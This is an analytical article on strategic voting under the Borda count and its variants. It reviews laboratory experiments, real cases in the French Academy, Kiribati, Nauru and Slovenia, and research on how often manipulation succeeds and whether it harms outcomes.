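When Kube and Puppe's informed voters knew only the others' preferences, every profile was manipulable, but just 14% of these voters cast a ballot that would have exploited this. The payments help to explain the low rate. Burying B raised the voter's earnings from 9 thalers to 14 if A won, but cut them to 3 if C won. If these were the only possible outcomes of burying, and a cautious ballot was sure to elect B, burying would raise average earnings only if it elected A more than 55% of the time. About three quarters of the uninformed voters were sincere, so both uninformed voters would be sincere in about 56% of committees. Burying was a somewhat better bet than this figure suggests, because some insincere ballots would still have let A win, but it was reasonable not to bury.

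Opinion polls don't necessarily solve this problem, because people can answer them strategically. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, Blue's supporters abstained from more than two thirds of the Borda polls, apparently to make Blue look harmless so that the other voters would bury each other's candidates. The other voters mostly ignored the polls. Forty-two Borda polls had a single leader, and that leader won or tied the following election only 18 times. Polls predicted results much better under plurality, where voters had less reason to mislead.

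People also have little chance to practise. These participants voted at most a few dozen times, far less often than the neural networks described earlier. A rule can therefore be manipulable in nearly every profile while few voters manage to exploit it, even if most of them try to vote strategically.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Kube and Puppe treat their 50% rate as an upper limit for real elections, because these are more complicated and the voters less practised. That is reasonable for voters who must work out their own ballots, as the participants did. But a campaign can do the calculation and tell its supporters how to rank the candidates.

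The groups were also very small. Dellis and Kröger calculate that with four voters, the last ballot can affect the result under both rules in 81% of possible three-candidate profiles and 89% of four-candidate ones. In a large electorate, success depends instead on coordination, which a test of one voter against three computers can't measure. *Voting for Compromises* describes three experiments with 5,820 participants, some of them in large electorates, and finds that Borda and approval voting avoid extreme outcomes better than plurality. But it compares the winning options, not the rates of insincere voting.

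Assigning preferences to participants lets researchers measure how sincerely they vote, but it removes loyalty to a candidate and any reluctance to misstate one's real opinions. The sums at stake were also small. In real elections, people who care strongly about the result might try harder to manipulate it, or might refuse to put a candidate they admire in last place.

Forsythe and colleagues and Granic both kept each group together for eight elections, so voters could learn from one another and influence later rounds. In the study by Forsythe and colleagues, two of the plurality groups took turns electing Orange and Green, which makes sense only if the same people will vote together again. Forsythe and colleagues also ran only one session of 28 people for each combination of rule and information, and Granic ran two. With so few separate sets of people, the thousands of recorded ballots are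 weaker evidence about differences between rules than their number suggests.

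## Strategic voting where Borda counts have been used

Researchers can't assign preferences to voters in real elections as they do in the laboratory, so evidence of strategic voting has to come from witnesses, known agreements between voters, or ballots that are hard to explain any other way. Few public bodies have used the Borda count. The four best-known cases, each with a different version of the rule, are the French Academy of Sciences, the parliament of Kiribati, national elections in Nauru and the minority seats in Slovenia.

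### The French Academy of Sciences

Borda was a member of the Academy, which adopted his method for electing new members. Voters ranked all the candidates, and the points fell by the same amount from each place to the next. Accounts disagree about the dates. *Trouble in Kiribati*, a book chapter by William Poundstone, says the Academy used the rule from 1784 until Napoleon joined in 1800 and demanded its removal. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, puts its use in the early 1800s.

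The evidence of strategic voting comes from people who were there. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that voters could help their favourite by ranking the main rival last. Pierre Daunou, a historian and fellow member, complained that academicians were doing this. His complaint is good evidence that some members did so, but it doesn't establish how many or whether they ever changed a result.

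Borda is supposed to have replied, "Mon scrutin n'est fait que pour d'honnêtes gens", or "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Modern accounts commonly cite the remark from Duncan Black's *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, published in 1958, but Borda died in 1799. A history published by the Mathematical Association of America says that any response Borda made to the objections of Condorcet, his best-known critic, either went unrecorded or has not been found. He also can't have been answering Daunou's essay on elections, which dates from 1803. Borda may well have said it, but it is safer to treat the line as a reported remark.

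The reply was less naive than it sounds. According to Poundstone, the Academy's ballots weren't secret and members more or less knew one another's opinions, so an insincere ballot risked some embarrassment.

Poundstone also quotes Warren Smith, a campaigner for range voting, on a hiring meeting at the NEC Research Institute. Smith recalls that the scientists ranked their favourites first and the strongest rivals last, and that "a non-entity was elected". This is the dark-horse outcome described earlier, but the only evidence for it is the memory of one participant, who is a committed opponent of the Borda count.

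### Kiribati's presidential nominations

The Pacific republic of Kiribati elects its president by plurality from three or four candidates, all of them members of parliament. From 1979 to 2002, parliament used a Borda count to choose the candidates if too many members wanted to stand. Each member ranked four names, which received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the other names received none. The four with the most points went on to the popular vote.

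In 1991 the country's first president had served the maximum number of terms, and four political groups put forward two names each. Reilly gives the result of the count:

| Candidate | Group | 1st places | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
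| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

Boanareke and Tinga were nominated although nobody ranked either of them first. Tito, the opposition leader, had ten first places and was excluded.

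Howard Van Trease, whose study of the contest Reilly draws on, reports that the government and Waaki ae Boou had agreed to exchange preferences. They wanted to nominate Teannaki and Teiwaki and keep out Tito and Tentoa, two of the country's most popular politicians. The totals fit this account. Boanareke and Tinga received 25 of the 41 second places and 26 of the 41 third places, while Teannaki and Teiwaki received 24 of the fourth places. Most of the allies therefore seem to have ranked their own leader first, the two minor candidates next, and their partner's leader fourth.

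Later events support the same reading. Boanareke and Tinga went back to their home islands and didn't campaign. Together they won less than 10% of the popular vote, and Teannaki became president.

The allies hardly needed to know how anyone else would vote. Any 26 of the 41 members could have filled all four places by spreading their points evenly over four candidates. Each of the four would get 65 points, and the other 15 members could give a rival at most 60. Teannaki and Teiwaki had 28 first places between them, two more than the 26 needed. But the allies needed discipline, because if three of those who ranked Tinga third had ranked Tito there instead, Tito would have beaten Tinga by 59 points to 57.

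This is the best-documented case of strategic voting in a real Borda count because it combines a reported agreement, a matching pattern of votes and two nominees who behaved as if they had never meant to win. The result under sincere voting is still uncertain. Tentoa received only three first-place votes and might have missed the final four even if everyone had voted sincerely. The opposition may have had its own arrangement, since the totals would also fit about ten members voting Tito > Bamatang > Teitiniman > Tentoa.

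The allies' aim also differed from that of burying in a single-winner election, because they were using the Borda count to choose weak opponents for a later plurality vote. The two minor candidates were useful to them because they were unpopular.

Van Trease wondered how long Kiribati would tolerate a system that let politicians eliminate popular candidates in this way. Parliament abolished it in 2002, after two more presidential elections, so the events of 1991 may not have been the reason.

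### Nauru's unequal weights

Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people, has elected its parliament since 1971 by the Dowdall system, a rule related to the Borda count. It is named after Desmond Dowdall, the justice secretary who proposed it. A first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on. Voting is compulsory, and voters must rank every candidate. The two or four candidates with the most points in each district win its seats.

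These weights change which kind of strategy is effective. With ten candidates, the largest gap a ballot can create between two of them is 9/10 of a point. Suppose a voter ranks x first and the main rival w second, a gap of 1/2. Burying w in last place adds 4/10 of a point, or 44% of the largest possible gap. Under the ordinary Borda count, the same move adds 8 points out of a possible 9, or 89%.

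Compromising, by contrast, gains more under Nauru's rule than under Borda. If a voter ranks a hopeless favourite first, x second and w last, raising x to first place adds 1/2 point under Nauru's rule, or 56% of the largest gap. Under Borda, it adds 1 point out of 9, or 11%. Nauru's voters therefore have much less reason to bury and much more reason to abandon a favourite who can't win. With several seats to fill, they may also want to help two candidates who are competing with each other, which makes the best ballot harder to work out.

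Reilly knew of no evidence that strategic voting had distorted Nauru's elections, but added that there was "precious little evidence for its absence, either". He thought strategic voting was unlikely in national elections because voters would need too much information and coordination. That argument is weaker for Nauru than for most countries, since most of its districts had only a few hundred voters.

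*Választás Nauruban* ("Election in Nauru"), a Hungarian newsletter, reports that candidates also give voters guides on how to rank the field tactically. It describes a district with twelve candidates and four seats in which the winner of the last seat was only sixth in first-place votes. The candidate who lost that seat had a strikingly large number of last-place votes. These could have come from a campaign to bury a strong rival, or from voters who truly disliked that person. The newsletter has no data to distinguish these explanations, so it is evidence that candidates encourage tactical ranking, but not of how many voters follow the advice.

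### Slovenia's minority seats

Slovenia formerly used the Borda count to fill the two parliamentary seats reserved for its Italian and Hungarian communities, and reference works still often list it as a user. It chose the rule partly in the hope that the winners would be acceptable to all the factions within each community. In February 2021 parliament replaced Borda with single-round majority voting, which observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) describe as first-past-the-post. *Elections to the National Assembly*, a page on the government website GOV.SI, attributes the change to the old system being too complex and doesn't mention manipulation.

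Voters didn't have to rank every candidate, and only about 42% ranked a second choice. Under Article 95 of the former *National Assembly Elections Act*, a first place earned as many points as there were candidates on the ballot, and each later place earned one point less than the place before it. A voter who named only one candidate therefore still gave that candidate full first-place points.

How much a voter gains by naming one candidate depends on what happens to the points for the empty places. There are three common treatments:

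- Rounding up gives the named candidates their usual points and the others nothing.
- Rounding down gives the lowest named candidate 1 point, the next one up 2 points and so on, so a short ballot is worth less.
- Averaging gives the named candidates their usual points and divides the remaining points equally among the others.

Suppose a voter sincerely ranks A > B > C > D, and B is A's main rival. On the usual scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the possible ballots give the candidates the following points.

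| Ballot | A | B | C | D | A's lead over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A > B > C > D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A > C > D > B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A only, rounding up | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A only, rounding down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A only, averaging | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Rounding up rewards voters who name only one candidate. Naming only one hurts B as much as burying does, without giving any points to C or D, so it avoids the danger of electing a candidate nobody wants. If everyone votes this way, the election becomes a plurality vote.

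Under rounding down, naming only A gains nothing against B and loses ground against C and D, so voters who want to hurt B have to fill in the whole ballot and put B last. The rule prevents the first tactic but still allows burying B, which is more dangerous. Under averaging, which lies in between, naming only A gains a point against B, makes no difference against C and loses a point against D, but burying B still works better.

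Slovenia's version gave voters an even stronger incentive to leave candidates off the ballot than ordinary rounding up does, because last place on a full ballot was worth 1 point. If unranked candidates get nothing, leaving B off the ballot hurts B more than ranking B last. With four candidates, naming only A gives A a 4-point lead over B, while a complete ballot can give A a lead of at most 3. In the 2008 election, unranked candidates got 1 point each, which removed this extra incentive but kept the one from ordinary rounding up.

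### How much the treatment of short ballots matters

In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) recounted 421 American ranked-ballot elections held between 2004 and 2023 to find out how often such details change the result. They compared five versions of Borda. Three used the ordinary scale and differed only in whether they rounded up, rounded down or averaged. The other two used averaging with larger gaps between the top places, giving six candidates 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points or 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1.

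All five versions elected the same candidate in 384 of the elections, or 91%. The three versions with averaging agreed in almost 96%. The treatment of short ballots thus seldom changes the winner if the ballots stay the same, but it greatly affects what voters could gain by changing them. The next table shows how often a group could have elected a candidate it preferred by naming fewer candidates, and how often by compromising.

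| Version | Naming fewer candidates | Compromising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding up | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| Averaging | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Rounding down | 0 | 20.4% |
| Averaging, 16–11–7–4–2–1 | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| Averaging, 32–16–8–4–2–1 | 12.1% | 17.6% |

No version does best in both columns. Rounding down rules out the first tactic but is the most open to compromising. Larger gaps at the top also increase what voters can gain by moving their second choice into first place.

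The treatment of incomplete ballots can decide the winner. In a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives, Sarah Vance had 52% of first places, and most of her supporters named nobody else. Rounding up elects her. Rounding down gives her 1 point instead of 3 from each of those single-name ballots, on Fox and Bruyns's scale, and elects her opponent Louis Flora. Averaging also elects Flora, by 92.5 points. Under averaging, 186 of the voters who ranked Vance > Flora > Bryant could have saved Vance by naming only her, since each would have taken half a point from Flora. Burying Flora below Bryant takes a full point from him, so only 93 of them would have been needed.

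A 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, had only two candidates. Aguilar received 11,902 first places and Thomas 11,358, but more of Thomas's supporters left the other candidate unranked. Fox and Bruyns's version of rounding up awards 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none to an unranked candidate, so Thomas would have won by 30,286 to 30,226. This absurd result comes from the scale rather than from rounding up itself. If second place had been worth 0, as last place is on the usual modern scale, leaving it blank would have made no difference and Aguilar would have won.

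The percentages in the table are not full manipulability rates, because Fox and Bruyns didn't test burying on complete ballots or combine the tactics. For averaging, the two columns add up to at most 36%, while Durand's American elections imply a coalitional rate of roughly 59% or more. Fox and Bruyns also included two-candidate races, which offer less room for manipulation.

They argue that these weaknesses would have little practical effect because voters would struggle to coordinate. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, for instance, 950 of 1,589 voters would have had to agree on a compromise despite having different first choices. This argument is reasonable for compromising but less convincing for rounding up, where a candidate only needs to ask supporters to vote for nobody else.

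### Why results alone don't reveal insincere ballots

More than half of the Slovenian voters named only one candidate, which the rule rewarded, but this doesn't prove that they were voting strategically. Voters also name one candidate when they have no view of the others or don't want to spend time on them. Some Slovenians may have thought they had no choice, because another article of the electoral law said that a voter could vote for only one candidate, and it was unclear whether this applied to the minority seats.

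The American voters used instant-runoff voting, under which leaving out lower choices can't help a first choice. In each of the five elections for which Fox and Bruyns print the ballots, between 30% and 60% of voters named only one candidate. The highest share, in Vance's race, is about the same as Slovenia's. A rate of 58% can therefore arise without any strategic motive, though Slovenian voters may still have had one.

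Burying is no easier to identify, because a ballot that buries B looks the same as one from a voter who honestly likes B least. Published results also often give only the number of first, second and later places for each candidate, as Kiribati's do, so nobody can check which names appeared together on a ballot. Researchers would need a separate record of the voters' opinions, such as a confidential survey.

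We also can't infer from these cases how often Borda voters act strategically. Kiribati held six presidential elections between 1982 and 1998, and the detailed evidence comes from the one Van Trease chose to analyse, a crucial contest with a surprising result. By 2002, Nauru had held about twelve national elections under its voting rule, and Reilly knew of no systematic study of any of them. A successful plot to exclude a party leader attracts attention, but failed attempts at burying and elections in which everyone votes sincerely do not.

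Even a complete count would mix very different situations. Kiribati's 41 voters belonged to organised groups and were choosing four nominees, Nauru's rule gives far less weight to lower places, and most Slovenian voters used only one place on the ballot. Most of the manipulability rates describe single-winner elections in which every voter must submit a full ranking and the points are equally spaced, and none of these three elections met all of those conditions.

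## Whether frequent manipulability counts against Borda

A high manipulability rate is a reason to reject the Borda count only if strategic voting does harm. The clearest harm is the election of a worse candidate. In one earlier example, 34 voters out of 100 overturn the choice of the other 66. In another, two camps of 49 bury each other's candidate and elect someone with two supporters.

Strategic voting also makes ballots harder to interpret. The political scientist William Riker argued that because nobody can ever rule out manipulation, no result can safely count as the will of the people. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) discusses his argument.

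Strategic voting also gives voters who are good at it more influence than those who are not. Satterthwaite made this objection in his 1973 doctoral thesis, and some evidence supports it. In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, Laiho (2026) cites research by Eggers and Vivyan which found that older and richer voters were better at voting strategically. In the Quebec experiment, people with stronger numeracy found the best Borda ballot more often.

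### Can strategic voting elect better candidates?

Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, disputes the claim that strategic voting leads to worse winners. He simulated elections with three candidates and 201 voters, drawing the rankings from impartial culture. Each voter also had a utility for their second choice that fell between their utilities for their first and last choices.

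The voters don't know one another's rankings. Each receives a noisy signal of every candidate's sincere Borda score, as if from a poll, and works out how likely each candidate is to finish ahead of each of the others. The voter then considers two insincere ballots. Burying the second choice makes sense if the voter dislikes that candidate and expects a close race between their top two. Raising the second choice to first place makes sense if the voter likes that candidate and expects their favourite to lose.

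For burying, Lehtinen calculates the expected gain as

gain = (1 − 2|p − 1/2|) × (utility of first choice − utility of second choice)

where p is the probability that the first choice finishes ahead of the second. The gain is largest when the two are level. The expected loss depends on the chance that the last choice wins instead.

Suppose a voter values three candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and thinks the first has a 0.7 probability of beating the second and a 0.8 probability of beating the third, while the second has a 0.7 probability of beating the third. Burying the second candidate brings a gain of 0.24 and an expected loss of about 0.04, so it is worth about 0.20. The voter buries only if this net gain exceeds a threshold representing reluctance to vote strategically. With a threshold of zero, about 60% of voters voted insincerely. With a threshold of 0.25, which Lehtinen considers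 most realistic, 10% to 12% did, and the voter in this example would vote sincerely.

Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each combination of settings and counted how often the candidate with the greatest total utility won. Strategic voting raised this share in almost every setting. It didn't only when voters acted on any expected gain, however small, and no candidate was much better liked than another as a second choice.

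An example shows why strategy can help. Suppose 55 voters rank A > B > C and value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. The other 45 rank B > A > C and value A at 0.1.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner | Winner's total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone votes sincerely | 155 | 145 | 0 | A | 59.5 |
| 11 B supporters bury A | 144 | 145 | 11 | B | 94.5 |
| All 45 B supporters bury A | 110 | 145 | 45 | B | 94.5 |
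| All 45 bury A, and 36 A supporters bury B | 110 | 109 | 81 | A | 59.5 |

A sincere Borda ballot places the second choice halfway between first and last. B's supporters have much more to gain from burying than A's supporters do, so more of them are likely to do it. The result then reflects how strongly people feel.

The example also shows the drawback, since 55 of the 100 voters prefer A. In Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voting consistently reduced the share of elections won by the Condorcet winner. Anyone who thinks that majorities should decide, however mild their preferences, can therefore read the same simulations as evidence against strategic voting. Lehtinen replies that if strength of feeling affects how people vote, it should also count when we judge the result. He reports that the gain in utility held under several ways of comparing utility between people.

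The benefit was only slightly smaller when the signals were very unreliable. It also remained when all the voters with one of the six rankings always voted sincerely. Voters who share a ranking may bury their second choice or raise it, depending on their beliefs and feelings, so their insincere ballots partly cancel out and making them sincere changes little. But the other five groups could still vote strategically in this test, so it doesn't cover an election in which only one well-organised camp does.

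Strategic voting helped in every setting when Lehtinen allowed only compromising, but when he allowed only burying, it helped only if some candidates were much more popular second choices than others.

The benefit depends on voters deciding for themselves. If a campaign tells all its supporters to bury the main rival, whether they do so no longer depends on how strongly they feel. Suppose that the 45 B supporters value A at 0.9 and the 55 A supporters value B at 0.1. If 11 B supporters follow the instruction, the total utility voters get from the winner falls from 95.5 to 50.5. Lehtinen's model excludes coalitions. His result also does not favour Borda in particular, because he found that strategic voting raised the same share under most common rules.

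### Who gains when everyone can respond?

Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016), in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, assume that voters can act in groups and that a result is stable only if no group can gain by changing its ballots. Economists call this a strong Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires only that no single voter can gain. Demeze and colleagues point out that the ordinary version allows absurd results, such as everyone voting for the worse of two candidates because no single ballot would change the outcome.

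When strategic voting changes the winner of a large three-candidate Borda election, between one half and two thirds of voters prefer the new winner to the sincere one. With m candidates, the upper limit on this share is 1 − 1/m. Plurality has the same limits.

Both limits follow from properties of Borda described earlier. Suppose that strategy replaces A with B. An informed majority can elect anyone it likes, so if most voters preferred A, they could restore A and the result would not be stable. At least half must therefore prefer B. For the upper limit, let q be the share who prefer B. Each of them sincerely gives B at least one point more than A, and each of the others gives A at most m − 1 points more than B. A can win the sincere count only if

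(1 − q)(m − 1) ≥ q, which means q ≤ 1 − 1/m

These are limits rather than averages, and they apply only to elections with a stable result. A Borda election may have no stable result, as in the earlier example where 51 voters rank A first and 49 rank A last.

If nobody responds, the balance can be much worse. Laiho cites a result by Campbell and Kelly (2014) that a single manipulator under Borda can leave about two thirds of the voters worse off when there are three candidates.

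Lehtinen's model and the equilibrium model of Demeze and colleagues would predict different winners in the 55–45 example. In Lehtinen's model B will probably win, because A's supporters have too little to gain from burying B. In the equilibrium model A's supporters bury B however small their loss, and the table's last row shows that 36 of them are enough to make A win again. Lehtinen's model thus favours candidates with intense support, while the equilibrium model favours majorities. Lehtinen also judges success by total utility, whereas Demeze and colleagues judge it by how many voters prefer each candidate.

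### How large is the loss?

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, studied ten manipulators who had only statistical information about how others would vote. In simulated elections with six candidates and 100 sincere voters, the manipulators elected their candidate in up to 68% of cases. Averaged over all elections, including those where manipulation failed, the winner's Borda score among the sincere voters fell by at most 4%. With nine candidates and real ballots from the Dublin West constituency in 2002, the largest average loss was just over 3%.

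The loss is small partly because the group is small. With six candidates, ten voters can make up at most 50 points, so they can elect only someone who was already close to winning. The 68% also includes elections that ten more sincere supporters would have swung. Larger coalitions can do more damage. When 34 voters overturned the choice of 66, the new winner's sincere Borda score was 19% lower than the old winner's.

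Laiho reviews two studies that are less favourable to Borda. Ianovski and colleagues (2022) found that single manipulators generally reduced welfare under the 15 rules they tested. Branzei and colleagues (2013) let voters take turns switching to their best reply until nobody wanted to change. In the worst case, the ratio of the sincere winner's score to the final winner's score grew in proportion to the number of voters under Borda but stayed close to 1 under plurality.

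Laiho questions Branzei and colleagues' choice to judge each rule by its own points. Under plurality, a new winner with almost as many first places as the old one counts as almost as good, even if most voters rank that candidate last. Kavner and Xia (2021) replaced plurality's points with other utilities and found that plurality's worst-case loss also grew with the number of voters, although strategic voting had a positive effect on average under impartial culture.

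### Saari's case for Borda

Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, argues that the main task of a voting rule is to capture what voters want, and that most rules fail because they discard information. One of his examples has 100 voters choosing among five actors:

- 40 voters rank A > Smith > D > B > C
- 29 voters rank B > Smith > D > C > A
- 21 voters rank C > Smith > D > B > A
- 10 voters rank D > Smith > C > B > A

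Plurality elects A, whom 60 voters like least. Instant-runoff voting eliminates Smith first and elects C, who has the lowest Borda score. Borda elects Smith, everyone's second choice, with 300 points to 220 for D. The example is a good argument for using the whole ranking, but Condorcet rules also do that and elect Smith.

Saari's argument against relying on separate head-to-head contests uses 30 voters and six candidates:

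- 10 voters rank Ann > Barb > Connie > Deanna > Elaine > Fred
- 10 voters rank Barb > Connie > Deanna > Elaine > Fred > Ann
- 10 voters rank Connie > Deanna > Elaine > Fred > Ann > Barb

A series of head-to-head votes can elect Fred if they are taken in a suitable order, even though everyone prefers Connie, Deanna and Elaine to him. Borda adds up all the head-to-head totals and elects Connie with 120 points, ahead of Barb and Deanna with 90 each.

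Yet 20 of the 30 voters prefer Barb to Connie. If they all vote Barb > Ann > Fred > Elaine > Deanna > Connie, Barb wins with 100 points and Connie comes last with 50, even though every voter sincerely ranks Connie in the top three. Majorities could overturn any winner here, because most voters prefer Ann to Barb and most prefer Fred to Ann. But Saari's defence depends on the information in voters' lower rankings, which burying distorts.

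Saari also argues that Borda is the most consistent positional rule when candidates drop out. Any contradiction that can occur between Borda's rankings of different sets of candidates can also occur under every other positional rule. With seven candidates, plurality allows over 10⁵⁰ times as many contradictions as Borda. This comparison counts possible contradictions, not how often they happen, so it has the same weakness as calling a rule manipulable because it can be manipulated at a single profile. Saari adds that Borda is the positional rule least open to successful manipulation, but this claim rests on his theorem about very small groups.

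Finally, he argues that Borda draws a divided group towards compromise. He proves that it is the only positional rule that generally has a proposal no alternative can defeat, and he cites Emerson's experience of using it with such groups. Emerson's experience is encouraging, but it is a practitioner's testimony, not a controlled comparison.

### Is insincere voting wrong in itself?

Dowding and van Hees argue that strategic voting need not be dishonest. A supporter of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in 2000 wanted Gore to win, given that Nader could not. They call this "sincere manipulation" and compare it to buying beer because you can't afford champagne. On their account, manipulation is insincere if the voter promotes one candidate in order to help a different one.

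A rule is immune to insincere manipulation exactly when it has a property called top-monotonicity. This means that if some voters submit new ballots that all rank the current winner first, that candidate still wins, whatever else has changed on those ballots. Plurality has this property because it counts only first places.

Compromising under Borda fits the idea of sincere manipulation, but burying doesn't, because it gives points to a candidate the voter hopes will lose. In the first burying example, the 49 A supporters rank A first either way, but B wins if they vote A > B > C and A wins if they all vote A > C > B. Anyone who accepts the distinction between sincere and insincere manipulation and cares about sincerity has a reason to prefer plurality to Borda.

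Laiho reports another defence, by Gschwend and Meffert (2017), who say that people use a ballot to state whom they want to vote for, not whom they like best, so a strategic vote isn't a lie. This argument is more convincing when voters mark one name than when they are told to rank candidates in order of preference.

Dowding and van Hees also answer Satterthwaite's practical objections, which are that strategic voting rewards skill, wastes effort, encourages people to hide their views, obscures politicians' voting records and makes results unpredictable. They reply that the chance to vote strategically encourages citizens to learn how the rule works and what others think, which is good for democracy. They think the real problem is unequal information. They add that people may hide their preferences even in a two-candidate race, for instance to persuade the other side that it doesn't need to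 turn out.

Laiho objects that this still leaves voters unequal, because people with more time and money can learn more. The misleading Borda polls in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues also cast doubt on the claim that voters will learn about one another. Dowding and van Hees themselves consider unpredictability the most serious objection, and accept that the drawbacks of manipulation may be very great in some cases.

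### What would a better measure include?

The plain manipulability rate does not reflect how other voters respond, how much the manipulators gain or how many manipulators are needed. Researchers have proposed measures that include each of these.

According to Laiho, Borda fared better when Favardin and Lepelley allowed the other voters to respond. Smith (1999) measured the manipulator's gain by how many places higher the manipulator ranks the new winner than the old one, and Carroll (2011) used the largest expected gain in utility. Chamberlin's 1985 study included a "margin for error", which measures whether a coalition can still succeed if its members coordinate badly. *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, by Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, combines the size of the manipulating coalitions with how common they are.

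Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, compare an insincere vote with extra sincere ones. They ask how many additional copies of a voter's sincere ballot would guarantee a result at least as good, for that voter, as the best insincere ballot. One of their examples, with 17 voters, has these ballots:

- 1 voter ranks A > B > C > D
- 1 voter ranks D > A > B > C
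- 4 voters rank B > C > D > A
- 4 voters rank C > D > A > B
- 7 voters rank D > C > B > A

D wins under both Borda and instant-runoff voting, and the first voter can elect C under either rule by voting C > A > B > D. Under Borda, D leads C by 36 points to 35, so two more copies of her sincere ballot would also elect C. Under instant-runoff voting, she would need 16 copies, enough for a majority, to be certain of a result as good for her as C.

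The table applies their worst-case formulas to 1,001 voters and five candidates.

| Rule | Extra sincere ballots needed in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| Borda | 3 |
| Plurality | 500 |
| Minimax | about 750 |
| Instant-runoff voting, Black's rule | 1,000 |

Borda's number is m − 2 however many people vote, because an insincere ballot gains at most m − 2 points on a rival and each extra sincere ballot gains at least one. Berker and colleagues prove that if a rule treats all voters alike and allows any candidate to win, it cannot guarantee a lower number for electorates of every size.

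This measure nearly reverses the order of the rules by manipulability rate because it reflects how powerful one insincere ballot can be in the worst possible profile, not how often such profiles occur or what a coalition could do. In a committee of seven choosing among five candidates, where a single ballot often matters, Borda and plurality both score 3.

According to Laiho, Wollesen (2025) argues in *Descriptive assumptions and normative justifications in social choice theory* that a measure of manipulability should reflect the reason for thinking manipulation bad. By that standard, the plain rate suits someone who worries that voters will regret having been sincere. Someone who worries about worse winners needs the average loss, and someone who worries about unequal influence needs to know how much skilled voters gain over unskilled ones. To assess the danger of electing a widely disliked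 candidate, we would need to know how often rival camps bury each other's candidates in the same election, and none of these directly measures that.
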